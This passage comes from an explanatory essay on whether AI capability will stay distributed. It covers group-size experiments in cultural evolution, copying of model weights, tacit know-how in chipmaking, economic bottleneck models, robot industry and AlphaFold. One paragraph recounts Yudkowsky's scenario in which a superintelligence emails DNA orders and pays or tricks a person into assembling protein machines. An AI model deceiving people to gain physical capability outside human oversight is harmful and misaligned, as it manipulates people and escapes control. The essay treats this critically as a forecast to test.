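In a 2013 laboratory experiment, the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each player watched a video on how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net, then spent 15 rounds drawing one or the other on a screen, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The game scored each design by how much food it would catch, and after every round players saw their teammates' designs and scores. In the groups of 8 and 16, the final tools were as good as those in the video or better. Nets earned more but were harder to make. In the smaller groups, nets became simpler over time and arrowheads never improved, according to Madan's *Bigger groups mean complex cultures*. The groups of 16 did about as well as the groups of 8, so the advantage of size may level off early.

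Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse after allowing for the fact that a group of 16 has many more chances than a pair to contain at least one person still making nets. Derex and colleagues (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that the theory expects group size to work through these extra chances. They also disputed the calculation and reported that individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, although that difference could have been chance (*P* = 0.11). The experiment therefore supports the part of the theory that says larger groups are better at preserving a skill, but offers little evidence that being in a larger group made each person more skilled.

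Other experiments have mostly had similar results, and Derex and Mesoudi count five from four research teams that found a benefit of group size. One exception is *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), in which people folded paper planes after studying earlier ones. Planes flew further over the generations only when each person had one earlier maker to learn from, rather than two or four. The extra examples may have been more than people could keep in mind. Even the planes that improved did no better than those of people working alone, so the experiment is weak evidence about skills that nobody could work out alone.

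How people are connected may matter as much as how many there are. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), people and learning programs made virtual artefacts, and groups produced more complex ones than any isolated individual could in the same time. Large populations that were only partly connected did best. Derex and Mesoudi explain that when everyone can see everyone else's work, they settle on the same solution and have nothing different left to combine. Groups that stay partly separate pursue different lines and can combine them later. People could also settle on the same solutions if most of the world took its advice from copies of one machine.

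### How much one person can hold

Vaesen and colleagues mention that large societies might also have complicated tools because they have specialists. A blacksmith who does nothing else can practise for decades. Only a few people need to learn from the blacksmith, so a society might get better at metalwork while its pool of learners shrinks.

The physicist César Hidalgo built a theory of economic growth on a related limit in his book *Why Information Grows* (2015). He uses the term "personbyte" for the most knowledge and know-how that one human nervous system can hold. To make anything that takes more than a personbyte, people have to divide the know-how among themselves and stay connected so that they can use it together. The connections take time and money and depend on trust. Past some size, it costs a firm less to buy a part from another firm than to make it, so the most complicated products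 come from networks of firms.

Hidalgo's limit would remain even if people copied without mistakes, as long as a lifetime is too short to learn everything. It also helps explain why industries are so hard to move. A country can buy a machine or hire a famous engineer, but it may have to rebuild most of a network like the one that produced Read's pencil before either is of much use.

The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, an unfinished draft, explains differently why specialists exist. He pictures people as farmers looking for the best way to grow a crop by trial and error. If they could all see everything that others had tried, they would know the same things. Because they see only part of it, some people know more about a particular area and can charge for their expertise. Cunningham expects AI to change this, since it could pool everyone's experience and, in some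 fields, find things that no human knows. He thinks language models have so far mostly pooled experience, which makes expertise in, say, an old programming language or a rare disease less valuable.

### Copying a trained model

A trained AI model stores what it has learned in a large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, so a thousand computers can run models with the same skill without anyone having to train apprentices. A model that has learned from the written records of metallurgy, shipping and law can help with all three, so it weakens Hidalgo's limit as well as Henrich's.

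In Henrich's formula, exact copying means *α* and *β* are both zero. A skill then needs no minimum number of holders, and a single stored file can preserve it even if everyone stops practising for a century. But the formula also gives zero improvement. Human learners improved on their teachers partly by making copying errors, and exact copying removes that source of improvement.

Machines would have to get their variation some other way, for example by having many copies try different approaches and training the next version on whatever worked best. Even with exact copying, progress would not necessarily be proportional to the number of copies. As a rough illustration, if Henrich's scatter stayed the same and only the copying loss were set to zero, a single learner would gain about 0.6*β* per round, a thousand would gain 7.5*β* and a million would gain 14.4*β*. A project with a million copies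 would therefore improve only about twice as fast as one with a thousand, while a project that finished its rounds ten times faster would improve ten times faster. If machine learning followed the same curve, rivals with far less computing power could stay fairly close, as long as they completed their rounds as quickly. But Henrich chose this curve largely because it made the algebra easy, and there is no strong reason to think machine learning follows it.

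Copies of a current AI model share less knowledge than the comparison with one giant mind suggests. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it runs, so what one copy learns on a job reaches the others only if that copy writes the lesson down for them or the developers use the record in later training. Copies that can pass on everything they know also tend to have the same blind spots, so a million of them are less like a million independent learners. Whether many copies of one model count as a distributed system is a separate dispute.

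Still, machines could spread skills much faster. People usually need years to train as a new kind of specialist, but once one version of a model has learned the skill, running more copies takes only computing power. This helps whoever owns the model. It also helps others if the weights can be downloaded or a rival steals them, because a skill that once took a generation of apprentices to pass on would then be copied in an afternoon.

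### Kasparov versus the World

Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate how much this matters because they are used to how badly humans cooperate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he lists reasons why adding people helps less than one would hope. Each student has to go through a whole education even if millions have already done so, and no known training reproduces the most remarkable people. Someone who has spent a day on a problem can only describe the resulting state of mind in words, and the listener then has to work to rebuild it.

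His example is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a World Team. More than fifty thousand people took part in the team at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated them, and a fifth strong player gave advice. The team chose its moves by majority vote, with about five thousand votes on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into anything.

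Yudkowsky noted that Kasparov beat five thousand people even though he had about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between brain cells, and they had about 10<sup>18</sup>. He argued that a team of AIs could have copied its strongest member's skill to all the others. One AI could also have studied a position and copied its exact state of mind to a hundred others, which would each examine a variation and then combine their findings.

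Yudkowsky later added in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World Team's online forum during the game, so he could see their reasoning but they could not see his. Yudkowsky wrote that this substantially weakened the evidence. The example already had a flaw, as he partly conceded, because few of the voters were strong enough to add anything. The game also gives some support to people who stress collective ability. As they would predict, the World Team played far above the level of its best members, and it lost to one of the strongest players in history, who could apparently see its plans.

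Yudkowsky has the impression that the world progressed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although it had far more scientists in the later period. He admits that he knows few fields well. The problems may be getting harder at about the rate at which new scientists arrive, or discoveries may have to build on one another in order, which extra people can't speed up much. On either explanation, thousands of copied AI scientists would run into the same limits.

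His other explanations involve human failings. Old scientists may refuse to change their minds, so a field has to wait for them to retire. An organisation may also have room for only a few people who feel their work is important, and the rest may stop trying. Yudkowsky is unsure about this second idea, which he calls the hero theory, but it would explain why a startup of ten people can seem as inventive as a company of ten thousand. If most of the loss comes from stubbornness and status, AIs could avoid much of it, and a single large project might gain far more from its size than any human institution has.

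Software developers can already do part of what Yudkowsky described. They can take a model that has worked on a problem for an hour and start a hundred copies from that point, each with everything the original had in its working memory. Combining what the copies then learn is harder, because they generally report back in text, which another copy has to read, much as a human manager would.

### What nobody has written down

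One argument on Yudkowsky's list also works against him. He suggests that universities know how to produce PhDs but not good scientists, whose skill may pass down through rare lines of teachers who could not fully explain it. If so, a machine trained on published papers would also lack the part they could not explain.

The sociologist Harry Collins found a clear case of this in the early 1970s, when he followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Its inventors had published the design, but no laboratory got one to work from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one. Even scientists who had built a working laser sometimes struggled to make a second.

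Chipmaking is the most important current example. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Its rivals Intel and Samsung could buy the same lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML. But they struggled for years to match the share of working chips TSMC got from each wafer. Much of TSMC's advantage must therefore come from how its engineers use the machines. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and engineers have to learn how a small change in one affects the rest.

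When TSMC built a factory in Arizona, it sent hundreds of new American engineers to Taiwan to train. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, announced that production would start in 2025 instead of 2024. He said Arizona had too few workers with the skill to install the equipment, and that the company would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. Even within one company using the same designs, transferring the know-how required moving people. The plant was making advanced chips by early 2025, and a TSMC executive had already said that its share of working chips was slightly higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. The need to transfer know-how delayed production by about a year, even with the willing help of the people who had it. A rival without that help should expect a much longer delay.

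Machines can learn some things that people can't put into words. People recognise faces without being able to explain how, and computers learned to do it from millions of labelled photographs. A machine needs a record of examples, but the record doesn't have to include an explanation. Much practical skill leaves no such record, because nobody photographs each attempt to align a laser or notes why a technician decided to wait another minute. Chip factories are unusual because their machines record so much. But those records belong to the factory's owner, and a model trained on them might leave the company even less often than its engineers do.

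### Novices with an AI at hand

Biology laboratories allow a more direct test, because researchers can give an AI model to people with no experience and see whether they can do the work. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models and the internet, the other only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core series, a difference that chance could easily explain.

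The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore can't rule out a useful benefit or a small harm, but it does rule out the large effect some people had expected, at least for those models and novices.

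AI helps much more with work on paper. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. On some of the tests, the novices with AI beat experts working without it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that novices with AI were much more likely to write a workable plan for an experiment.

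We would expect this gap between planning and doing if the missing knowledge is tacit. Someone who has never handled a pipette may not notice a mistake and so doesn't ask about it, whereas an experienced colleague nearby would see it. But the trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind the best ones now, and participants typed questions about work the model mostly could not see. A model that watched the bench through a camera could correct mistakes the novice had missed, and robots might eventually do the handling themselves. The trial is good evidence that people did not easily pick up hands-on know-how by chatting with a model in 2025, but much weaker evidence about how long that will last.

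## Progress that needs many tools and materials at once

A machine that learned everything the engineers in a chip factory know, including what they have never put into words, would still need the factory. In Vinding's network model, improving one tool helps less and less while the others stay the same.

James Watt patented his main improvement to the steam engine in 1769, but for years no workshop could bore a large cylinder round enough for the piston to fit tightly. The ironmaster John Wilkinson managed it in 1775 with a machine he had designed for boring cannon. One of Watt's first commercial engines then blew air into Wilkinson's blast furnace, which made iron for more machines. Even if Watt had been clever enough to design a better engine, he would still have needed someone to bore the cylinder.

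### Making one chip

The chips that run AI models depend on an unusually long chain of such tools. Furnaces melt purified silicon in quartz crucibles, and most of the quartz that is pure enough comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A machine pulls a single crystal out of the melt, and saws slice the crystal into wafers 300 millimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half of the world's wafers.

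A chip factory then prints circuits onto the wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells machines that can print with it. A generator releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. A laser from the German firm Trumpf hits each droplet twice, once to flatten it and once to turn it into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. Zeiss, another German firm, polishes the mirrors so finely that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes and has about 100,000 parts. ASML spent more than 6 billion euros over 17 years on the technology.

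Printing also needs a light-sensitive coating, which comes mostly from Japan. Between rounds of printing, machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron etch the pattern into the wafer and add new films, some only a few atoms thick. A wafer takes about three months to go through all the steps.

An AI chip also needs fast memory right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory by stacking chips and connecting them through tiny vertical holes. TSMC places the stacks and the processor on a thin slice of silicon that connects them, then mounts the assembly on a small board. The insulating film in such boards comes almost entirely from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company. This last stage, called packaging, limited supply in 2023. That September, TSMC's chairman said the shortage was in packaging capacity, not in the AI chips themselves, and would take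 about a year and a half to ease.

No country has the whole chain, so even a leader in AI depends on suppliers abroad. This keeps capability distributed, but it also gives power to whoever holds a scarce link. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. Links can also break by accident, as in 2024, when a hurricane stopped the Spruce Pine mines for several weeks. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such inputs weak links and warns that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can do great harm.

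### How much unlimited thinking could add

Economists often describe inputs that need one another with this formula:

*Y* = [*sC<sup>ρ</sup>* + (1 − *s*)*P<sup>ρ</sup>*]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

*Y* is output, *C* is thinking work, and *P* is physical inputs such as machines, materials and energy. *s* is the weight of thinking work. If *C* and *P* both start at 1, *s* is also the share of total cost that goes to thinking. *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At *σ* = 0, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

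If *s* = 0.5, *σ* = 0.5 and *P* stays at 1, then *ρ* = −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(0.5/*C* + 0.5). As thinking work grows without limit, 0.5/*C* approaches zero and output approaches 2. For the same reason, if a project takes a month of planning and a month of building, making the planning instant means it takes one month instead of two, so a team can finish twice as many projects in the same time.

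If *σ* = 2/3, then *ρ* = −0.5, and even unlimited thinking work can at most quadruple output. If *σ* = 1, the formula becomes *Y* = √(*CP*) and output has no ceiling, but thinking work must still grow a hundredfold to raise output tenfold.

| Thinking work (*C*) | Output if *σ* = 0.3 | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 2/3 | Output if *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 3.16 |
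| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 3.31 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | 4 | no ceiling |

For any *σ* below 1, the ceiling is *P* × [1/(1 − *s*)]<sup>*σ*/(1 − *σ*)</sup>, which rises steeply as *σ* approaches 1. If thinking makes up half the cost, unlimited thinking would multiply output by 512 at *σ* = 0.9, so a modest error in *σ* can completely change the conclusion. The ceiling also rises with thinking's share of the cost. At *σ* = 0.5, it is 2 when that share is half and 10 when it is 90 percent.

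The ceiling is proportional to *P*, so an economy that has reached it can grow only as fast as its physical inputs. Most of the disagreement below is about *σ* or how fast *P* could grow.

### What economists conclude about *σ*

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes their result as follows. Machines that replaced people in generating ideas could in principle cause a growth singularity, in which output becomes infinite in a finite time, but in practice the sectors that are hard to improve would hold growth down. The paper thus treats the limit on growth as dependent on which tasks machines leave undone.

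Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume *σ* = 0.3 between the many tasks that make up the economy. They base this partly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. These values should be upper limits, because the firms studied could also hand new tasks to machines. They also point to computers' share of income in American business, which fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, although computing power became enormously more plentiful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, we would expect that share to have risen. But these figures predate most of the current spending on data centres.

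At *σ* = 0.3, the gains from AI look small. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in software would raise total output by less than 1 percent. They estimate that thinking work someone could do remotely at a computer accounts for about a third of output. Infinite productivity in all of that work would raise total output by less than a fifth at *σ* = 0.3, but would more than triple it at *σ* = 0.75.

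In their simulations, machines take over more tasks over time, including research tasks. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above their old trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth starts at 4.2 percent and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income means the model is missing some limit, so the date is better read as the point where the model stops being useful.

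The weakest part of the work is its measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked a research tool built on ChatGPT what share of tasks machines had done in each period, and they call the measurement heroic. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have. If automation happened at half the pace ChatGPT reported, this minimum drops to 0.1 points.

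In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) works out how much bottlenecks matter in research. He had earlier helped estimate their strength in hundreds of scientific fields, and the median was about *σ* = 0.5. That study compared teams made up of different people, so the number may not apply to machines. He also makes a simpler argument that computers can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

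In his main example, a third of research spending goes on machines and the rest on people. Infinitely productive machines would speed up research by a factor of 2.25. This is more than the 1.5 that the formula above gives, because a laboratory can hire more people with the money it saves on machines. If AI can do only half of the machine work, and the rest needs equipment such as microscopes, telescopes and particle accelerators, the factor falls to 1.44.

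Much larger gains come only if AI also takes over tasks that human researchers now do. If unlimited intelligence did a quarter of those tasks, progress would be at most four times as fast. If it did 90 percent of them, progress could be up to 225 times as fast. Benjamin Jones therefore expects pure mathematics and software design to speed up far more than drug development. The wave of mathematical results that AI produced in 2026 fits this expectation, but it provides little evidence about fields where experiments take up most of the time.

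Two other papers focus on the physical side of the economy. Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that the returns to intelligence level off however fast AI grows, because physical capital grows more slowly. In their account, AI takes over thinking tasks first and pushes people towards physical work. That would ease the physical bottleneck for a while, since *P* includes human physical labour. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses nearly the same formula as above, but counts computing hardware and robots as physical capital. Machines and their operators, whether human or AI, are useless without each other.

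Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists and AI companies to these weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Charles Jones's essay on the blog Conversable Economist, stresses that Jones accepts very rapid progress in AI itself. Some critics accept the framework but expect faster growth than Jones does. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, the blogger quotes 13 percent growth by 2040 as Jones's fastest scenario and expects at least 30 percent, because he thinks automation will come sooner.

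*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows how the speed of automation can matter more than *σ*. Its model has several research sectors that help one another, and extra output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if machines take over new tasks fast enough, because the scarce tasks become plentiful before they can hold back the rest. Economists broadly agree that *σ* is below 1, but this alone does not settle whether growth could explode.

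### Slower growth and near-perfect motors

Vinding bases his case for many bottlenecks partly on the record of economic growth. The world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s, although computers surpassed people at more and more tasks in between. He also notes that the economy has doubled about three times since 1960 without growth speeding up, while in earlier history three doublings always brought faster growth. This counts against extrapolations like Hanson's, which predict a new, faster growth mode.

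Growth has changed little since then. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, rebounded by about 6 percent in 2021, and has since grown at about 3 percent a year or slightly less, according to the World Bank.

The main reply is that population growth has slowed too. World population grew by about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and 1.2 percent in the 2010s, and it now grows by about 0.9 percent. This accounts for a little over a third of the slowdown in output growth between the 1960s and the 2010s. Growth in output per person still slowed, from a bit over 3 percent a year to a bit under 2 percent. Some of that slowdown came from the end of a one-time recovery in which Western Europe and Japan rebuilt after the war and caught up with American methods.

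For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Once richer families began having fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra people. A reader who discussed the essay with Vinding argued that AI could restore the loop, because a company can turn money into more machine workers within days. On this view, the slowdown in growth is a reason to expect faster growth once machines can do what people do.

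Vinding answered that the number of ideas per person has also fallen, so even a much larger workforce of machines might not be enough. The evidence for this decline is not very good. One of his graphs relies on a history of science by Isaac Asimov, which probably misses recent discoveries whose importance nobody had yet recognised.

The growth record is also a poor guide to whether growth will become explosive. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy in which machines eventually do everything and one in which 3 percent of tasks always need people follow almost the same path for 75 years. Vinding calls each of his trends only weak evidence on its own.

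His other argument is that some technologies are approaching physical limits. Electric motors, pumps, hydroelectric plants and power lines already work at around 90 percent efficiency, so engineers can't make them twice as efficient. Signals already cross the planet at close to the speed of light. Solar cells have become about forty times as efficient since the late nineteenth century, but their efficiency can at most roughly double from here. Transistors are approaching sizes at which electrons leak through barriers that should stop them.

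These limits apply to how much a machine gets out of each unit of input, but people can still build more machines. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s because manufacturers learned to make them cheaply and in huge numbers, while the panels' efficiency improved only modestly. New inventions can also avoid an old limit. Vinding accepts this but replies that growth must then come mostly from building more, which requires more factories, mines and power stations. He doubts that software can make those multiply much faster than they do now.

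### Machines that build machines

All the ceilings in the table assume fixed physical inputs, an assumption that people who expect very fast growth reject. A narrow program improves one tool and leaves the other bottlenecks in place, but a general-purpose machine could design a better drill, plan a power line, and control the robot that repairs a transformer. If machines also did the physical work, their output could fund more machines, and *P* would grow with *C*.

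The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this situation and found that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically by itself. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

In the simplest version, growth equals *iA* − *δ*, where *i* is the share of output that people invest, *A* is the yearly output of each dollar's worth of machines, and *δ* is the share of machines that wears out each year. At present, each dollar of capital, including houses and roads, produces about 40 cents of output a year, people invest about 20 percent of output, and about 5 percent of capital wears out, which gives 3 percent growth (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05). For output to double roughly every year, people might have to invest half of it in machines that each produced twice their value annually. That is possible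 for some factories, but the whole economy is far from it today.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three stages by which industrial growth might speed up. AI systems first direct human workers, which spreads expert skill to people who lack it. Robots then replace the workers, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots and their factories could double about once a year using roughly today's physical technology. Later, machines that place individual atoms might copy themselves in days or weeks. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and argue that self-improvement is more plausible in physical industry than in software. One reason to think so is that building a second factory doesn't require a new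 idea.

Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. China makes roughly 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods. If its factories doubled their output every year while everyone else's grew by 3 percent, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined after about fifteen months. They suggest that an authoritarian state might develop general AI later than its rivals and still overtake them in industry. A head start in robots and factories that others could not match quickly would be enough, even if the state had no technical secrets. The calculation assumes that the country could get all its materials and parts without the countries it was outgrowing.

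This last assumption is hard to meet. In 1980 a NASA study sketched a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that would build a copy of itself from lunar soil in about a year. Even on paper, the designers found it hard to make the factory produce all of its own parts, and they expected to ship small, complicated ones such as computer chips from Earth. A robot economy would face the same difficulty with the chip supply chain. Robots that could build everything except lithography machines would multiply only as fast as ASML delivered those machines.

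Robots have not yet started to multiply in this way. Factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, almost the same number as the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The number in use grew by about 9 percent, a rate that would double it every eight years. China installed more than half of the new robots.

Most of these machines repeat fixed movements, so the humanoid robots now in development are a better test of whether robots can do varied work. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots from the company Figure spent much of that year loading metal parts for welding, which is useful but only one task. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla's humanoid robots were not yet doing a meaningful amount of work in its factories.

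Vinding expects robots to keep spreading gradually, at roughly their present rate. His critic answered that a technology's growth rate before it overtakes the old one is a poor guide to its growth afterward. Someone in 1975 would have learned more about the future of personal computers by asking when they would beat the typewriter than by extrapolating their sales. The robot figures so far are compatible with both positions, since no robot yet matches an ordinary worker across the range of factory tasks.

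Automated laboratories have got further, but only on certain kinds of experiment. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the laboratory had probably made no new materials and that its software had misread the measurements. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a better result. GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots, which ran more than 36,000 reactions, and the work cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by about 40 percent. People still prepared and loaded the materials, and the test used one well-understood protein. The experiment shows that AI can remove the wait for human planning in a laboratory already built around robots.

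The supply of chips and electricity gives the clearest evidence on physical limits. SK Hynix said in late 2025 that customers had already bought all the memory it would make in 2026, and a new memory factory takes years to build. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, with AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Total use would grow by about 16 percent a year, even though the companies involved have enormous sums to spend.

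The agency blames delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Companies have planned far more data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland than the grids there can now support, and they won't build them all. The same shortages limit how much computing power is left for AI research.

Some of these limits are partly administrative. A typical US power project that started operating in 2023 had first requested a grid connection nearly five years earlier, and much of the wait went on studies and negotiations. AI might shorten the studies. Companies can also generate power on site. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, using mobile gas turbines while it waited for a full grid connection. But xAI needed an existing building, and it relied on other companies for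 the chips and turbines. If many firms did the same at once, they would soon run short of turbines.

The 2026 evidence supports Vinding's view of the present, because the physical economy has not sped up to match AI's progress. It is weaker evidence about a world with capable robots. People still do nearly all the work of building power lines and factories, so the claim that general machines could work on every bottleneck at once has not been tested.

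### What followed from protein structure prediction

In 2013, Yudkowsky made a forecast about how quickly thinking could create new tools, and it has since become testable. It concerned proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes that largely determine what they do. For decades, biologists could not reliably predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Yudkowsky expected that solving this problem would open a path to fast infrastructure, meaning physical tools that a machine could build and improve much faster than human industry does.

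He had described the route in a 2008 book chapter. A superintelligent machine would first work out how proteins fold and design some that acted as tiny machines. It would then email the DNA sequences to companies that make DNA to order, and pay someone to mix the contents of the vials or trick them into doing it. The mixture would assemble itself into a primitive machine that could follow instructions and build better machines. The chip supply chain would no longer matter to the argument, because the superintelligent machine would use the much shorter supply chain of biology.

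Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting the structures of single proteins in November 2020. By July 2022 the company had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, free for anyone to use. The project's leaders shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The other half went to David Baker, whose laboratory designs proteins that do not exist in nature.

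Biologists now routinely use predicted protein structures, and designers can often make a protein that sticks to a chosen target after testing a few dozen candidates. Enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions, are harder to design, and designed enzymes are usually much less efficient than natural ones. Nobody has built a protein machine that assembles other objects on instruction, and neither factories nor drug trials have become much faster.

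The outcome is evidence that predicting structure was only one of several bottlenecks. Researchers cannot tell from its shape exactly how a protein moves, whether it will work inside a cell, or how a hundred different proteins will behave together, so they still have to make the molecules and test them.

But AlphaFold is a specialised program, and Yudkowsky was describing a mind that could also have solved the later steps. Six years is also not long for researchers to learn to use a new tool. Machinery that copies itself quickly is physically possible, since a bacterium in a rich broth can copy itself in about twenty minutes. However, evolution took a very long time to produce that machinery, and it makes only more bacteria.

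AlphaFold also depended on decades of laboratory work. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades, many of them with X-rays from particle accelerators. There is no comparable archive of how artificial protein machines behave, so an AI designing them would have to run many of the experiments itself or find a way to do without them.

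## One general model or many specialised systems

Many firms could each own a specialised program like AlphaFold, but a single general system like the machine in Yudkowsky's forecast could have one owner. Whether capability stays distributed therefore depends partly on whether general ability requires a single system.

### General ability from narrow parts

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI to develop as a large collection of systems that each handle a limited kind of task. He calls these systems services, and they include developing new services. He compared this to a large organisation. A chemical company can do things that none of its employees could do alone, because some of them know organic chemistry and others know finance, engineering or customer relations. They can learn these subjects separately and at the same time, since very little of organic chemistry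 depends on finance.

The collection would need some way to send each task to the right service. Drexler suggested a method that neural networks already used. A network turns the description of a task into a list of hundreds of numbers, which works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions. Each service gets a position on the same map. The closeness of a task **a** and a service **b** is the cosine of the angle between them,

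cos *θ* = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

which is near 1 for a good match and near 0 for an unrelated pair. The system passes the task to the nearest service. If nothing is near enough, it passes the task to a development service, which adapts an old system or trains a new one. The online retailer Alibaba was already using this kind of search to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. Drexler thought that a collection like this, once it could cover any new task, would simply be general AI, even though no single agent ran it.

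Drexler also pointed out that a large network may divide its work internally. In 2017, researchers at Google built a translation system containing thousands of small networks, with a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The small networks specialised during training, although nobody had assigned them specialities. Drexler concluded that giving a complicated job to one opaque system would merely hide the division of labour inside it.

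In *The Platform*, an essay from his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler uses the term "implementation capacity" for people's ability to reach broad goals by designing, developing, producing, deploying and adapting complicated systems. He expects AI to speed up every one of these stages, slowly at first, while people set the direction. Besides using robots for production, AI could design machines that make one product very quickly, such as assembly machines that can put together more than 300 million units a year but can do nothing else.

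The shortages of chips, transformers and grid connections affect production and deployment much more than design, so those two stages would probably limit the pace. The essay also leaves open who would do the design work. One general model could work at every stage, and a society's implementation capacity would grow just as fast.

Hanson reached a similar conclusion to Drexler's by a different route. In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, he praised Cyc, a project whose staff had been typing common-sense facts into a computer since 1984. He believed that a mass of detailed knowledge matters more than a clever design for a mind, and that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Decades of typing never made Cyc generally capable, but his claim about knowledge has held up better. Today's leading models use broadly similar designs, and much of their ability comes from the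 vast amount of text they learned from, although better training methods have also mattered a lot. But Hanson expected detailed knowledge to build up across many systems and firms, whereas training on most of the written record puts it into a single model.

### What pretrained models changed

In his January 2019 report, Drexler thought it would be surprising if a single design were the best one for playing Go, recognising faces and translating English into French. He also doubted that "single-system generalization" meant anything across the whole range of human knowledge. Within a few years, the leading systems for text and many of those for images used one network design, the transformer, and a single large language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions.

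Developers now train one large model on a very broad collection of text and other data (pretraining), then adapt it to a particular job with a little extra training or just written instructions. Suppose, for illustration, that an industry has 1,000 tasks and that training a separate system for each costs $10 million. Automating all of them would cost $10 billion. If a general model costs $2 billion to train and $100,000 to adapt to each task, the total is $2.1 billion, and each further task costs $100,000 instead of $10 million. With costs like these, few companies would train a new system from scratch for each task.

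This is the main objection to Drexler's picture, and it changes who can own general ability. The expensive part is now a single model, and only developers with a great deal of money can build one at the frontier. Thousands of firms can offer services on top of it, but their products are all built on a few base models and share their faults. Machines may also take over tasks in quick succession, because developers will have already paid most of the cost of automating the last task when they automated the first.

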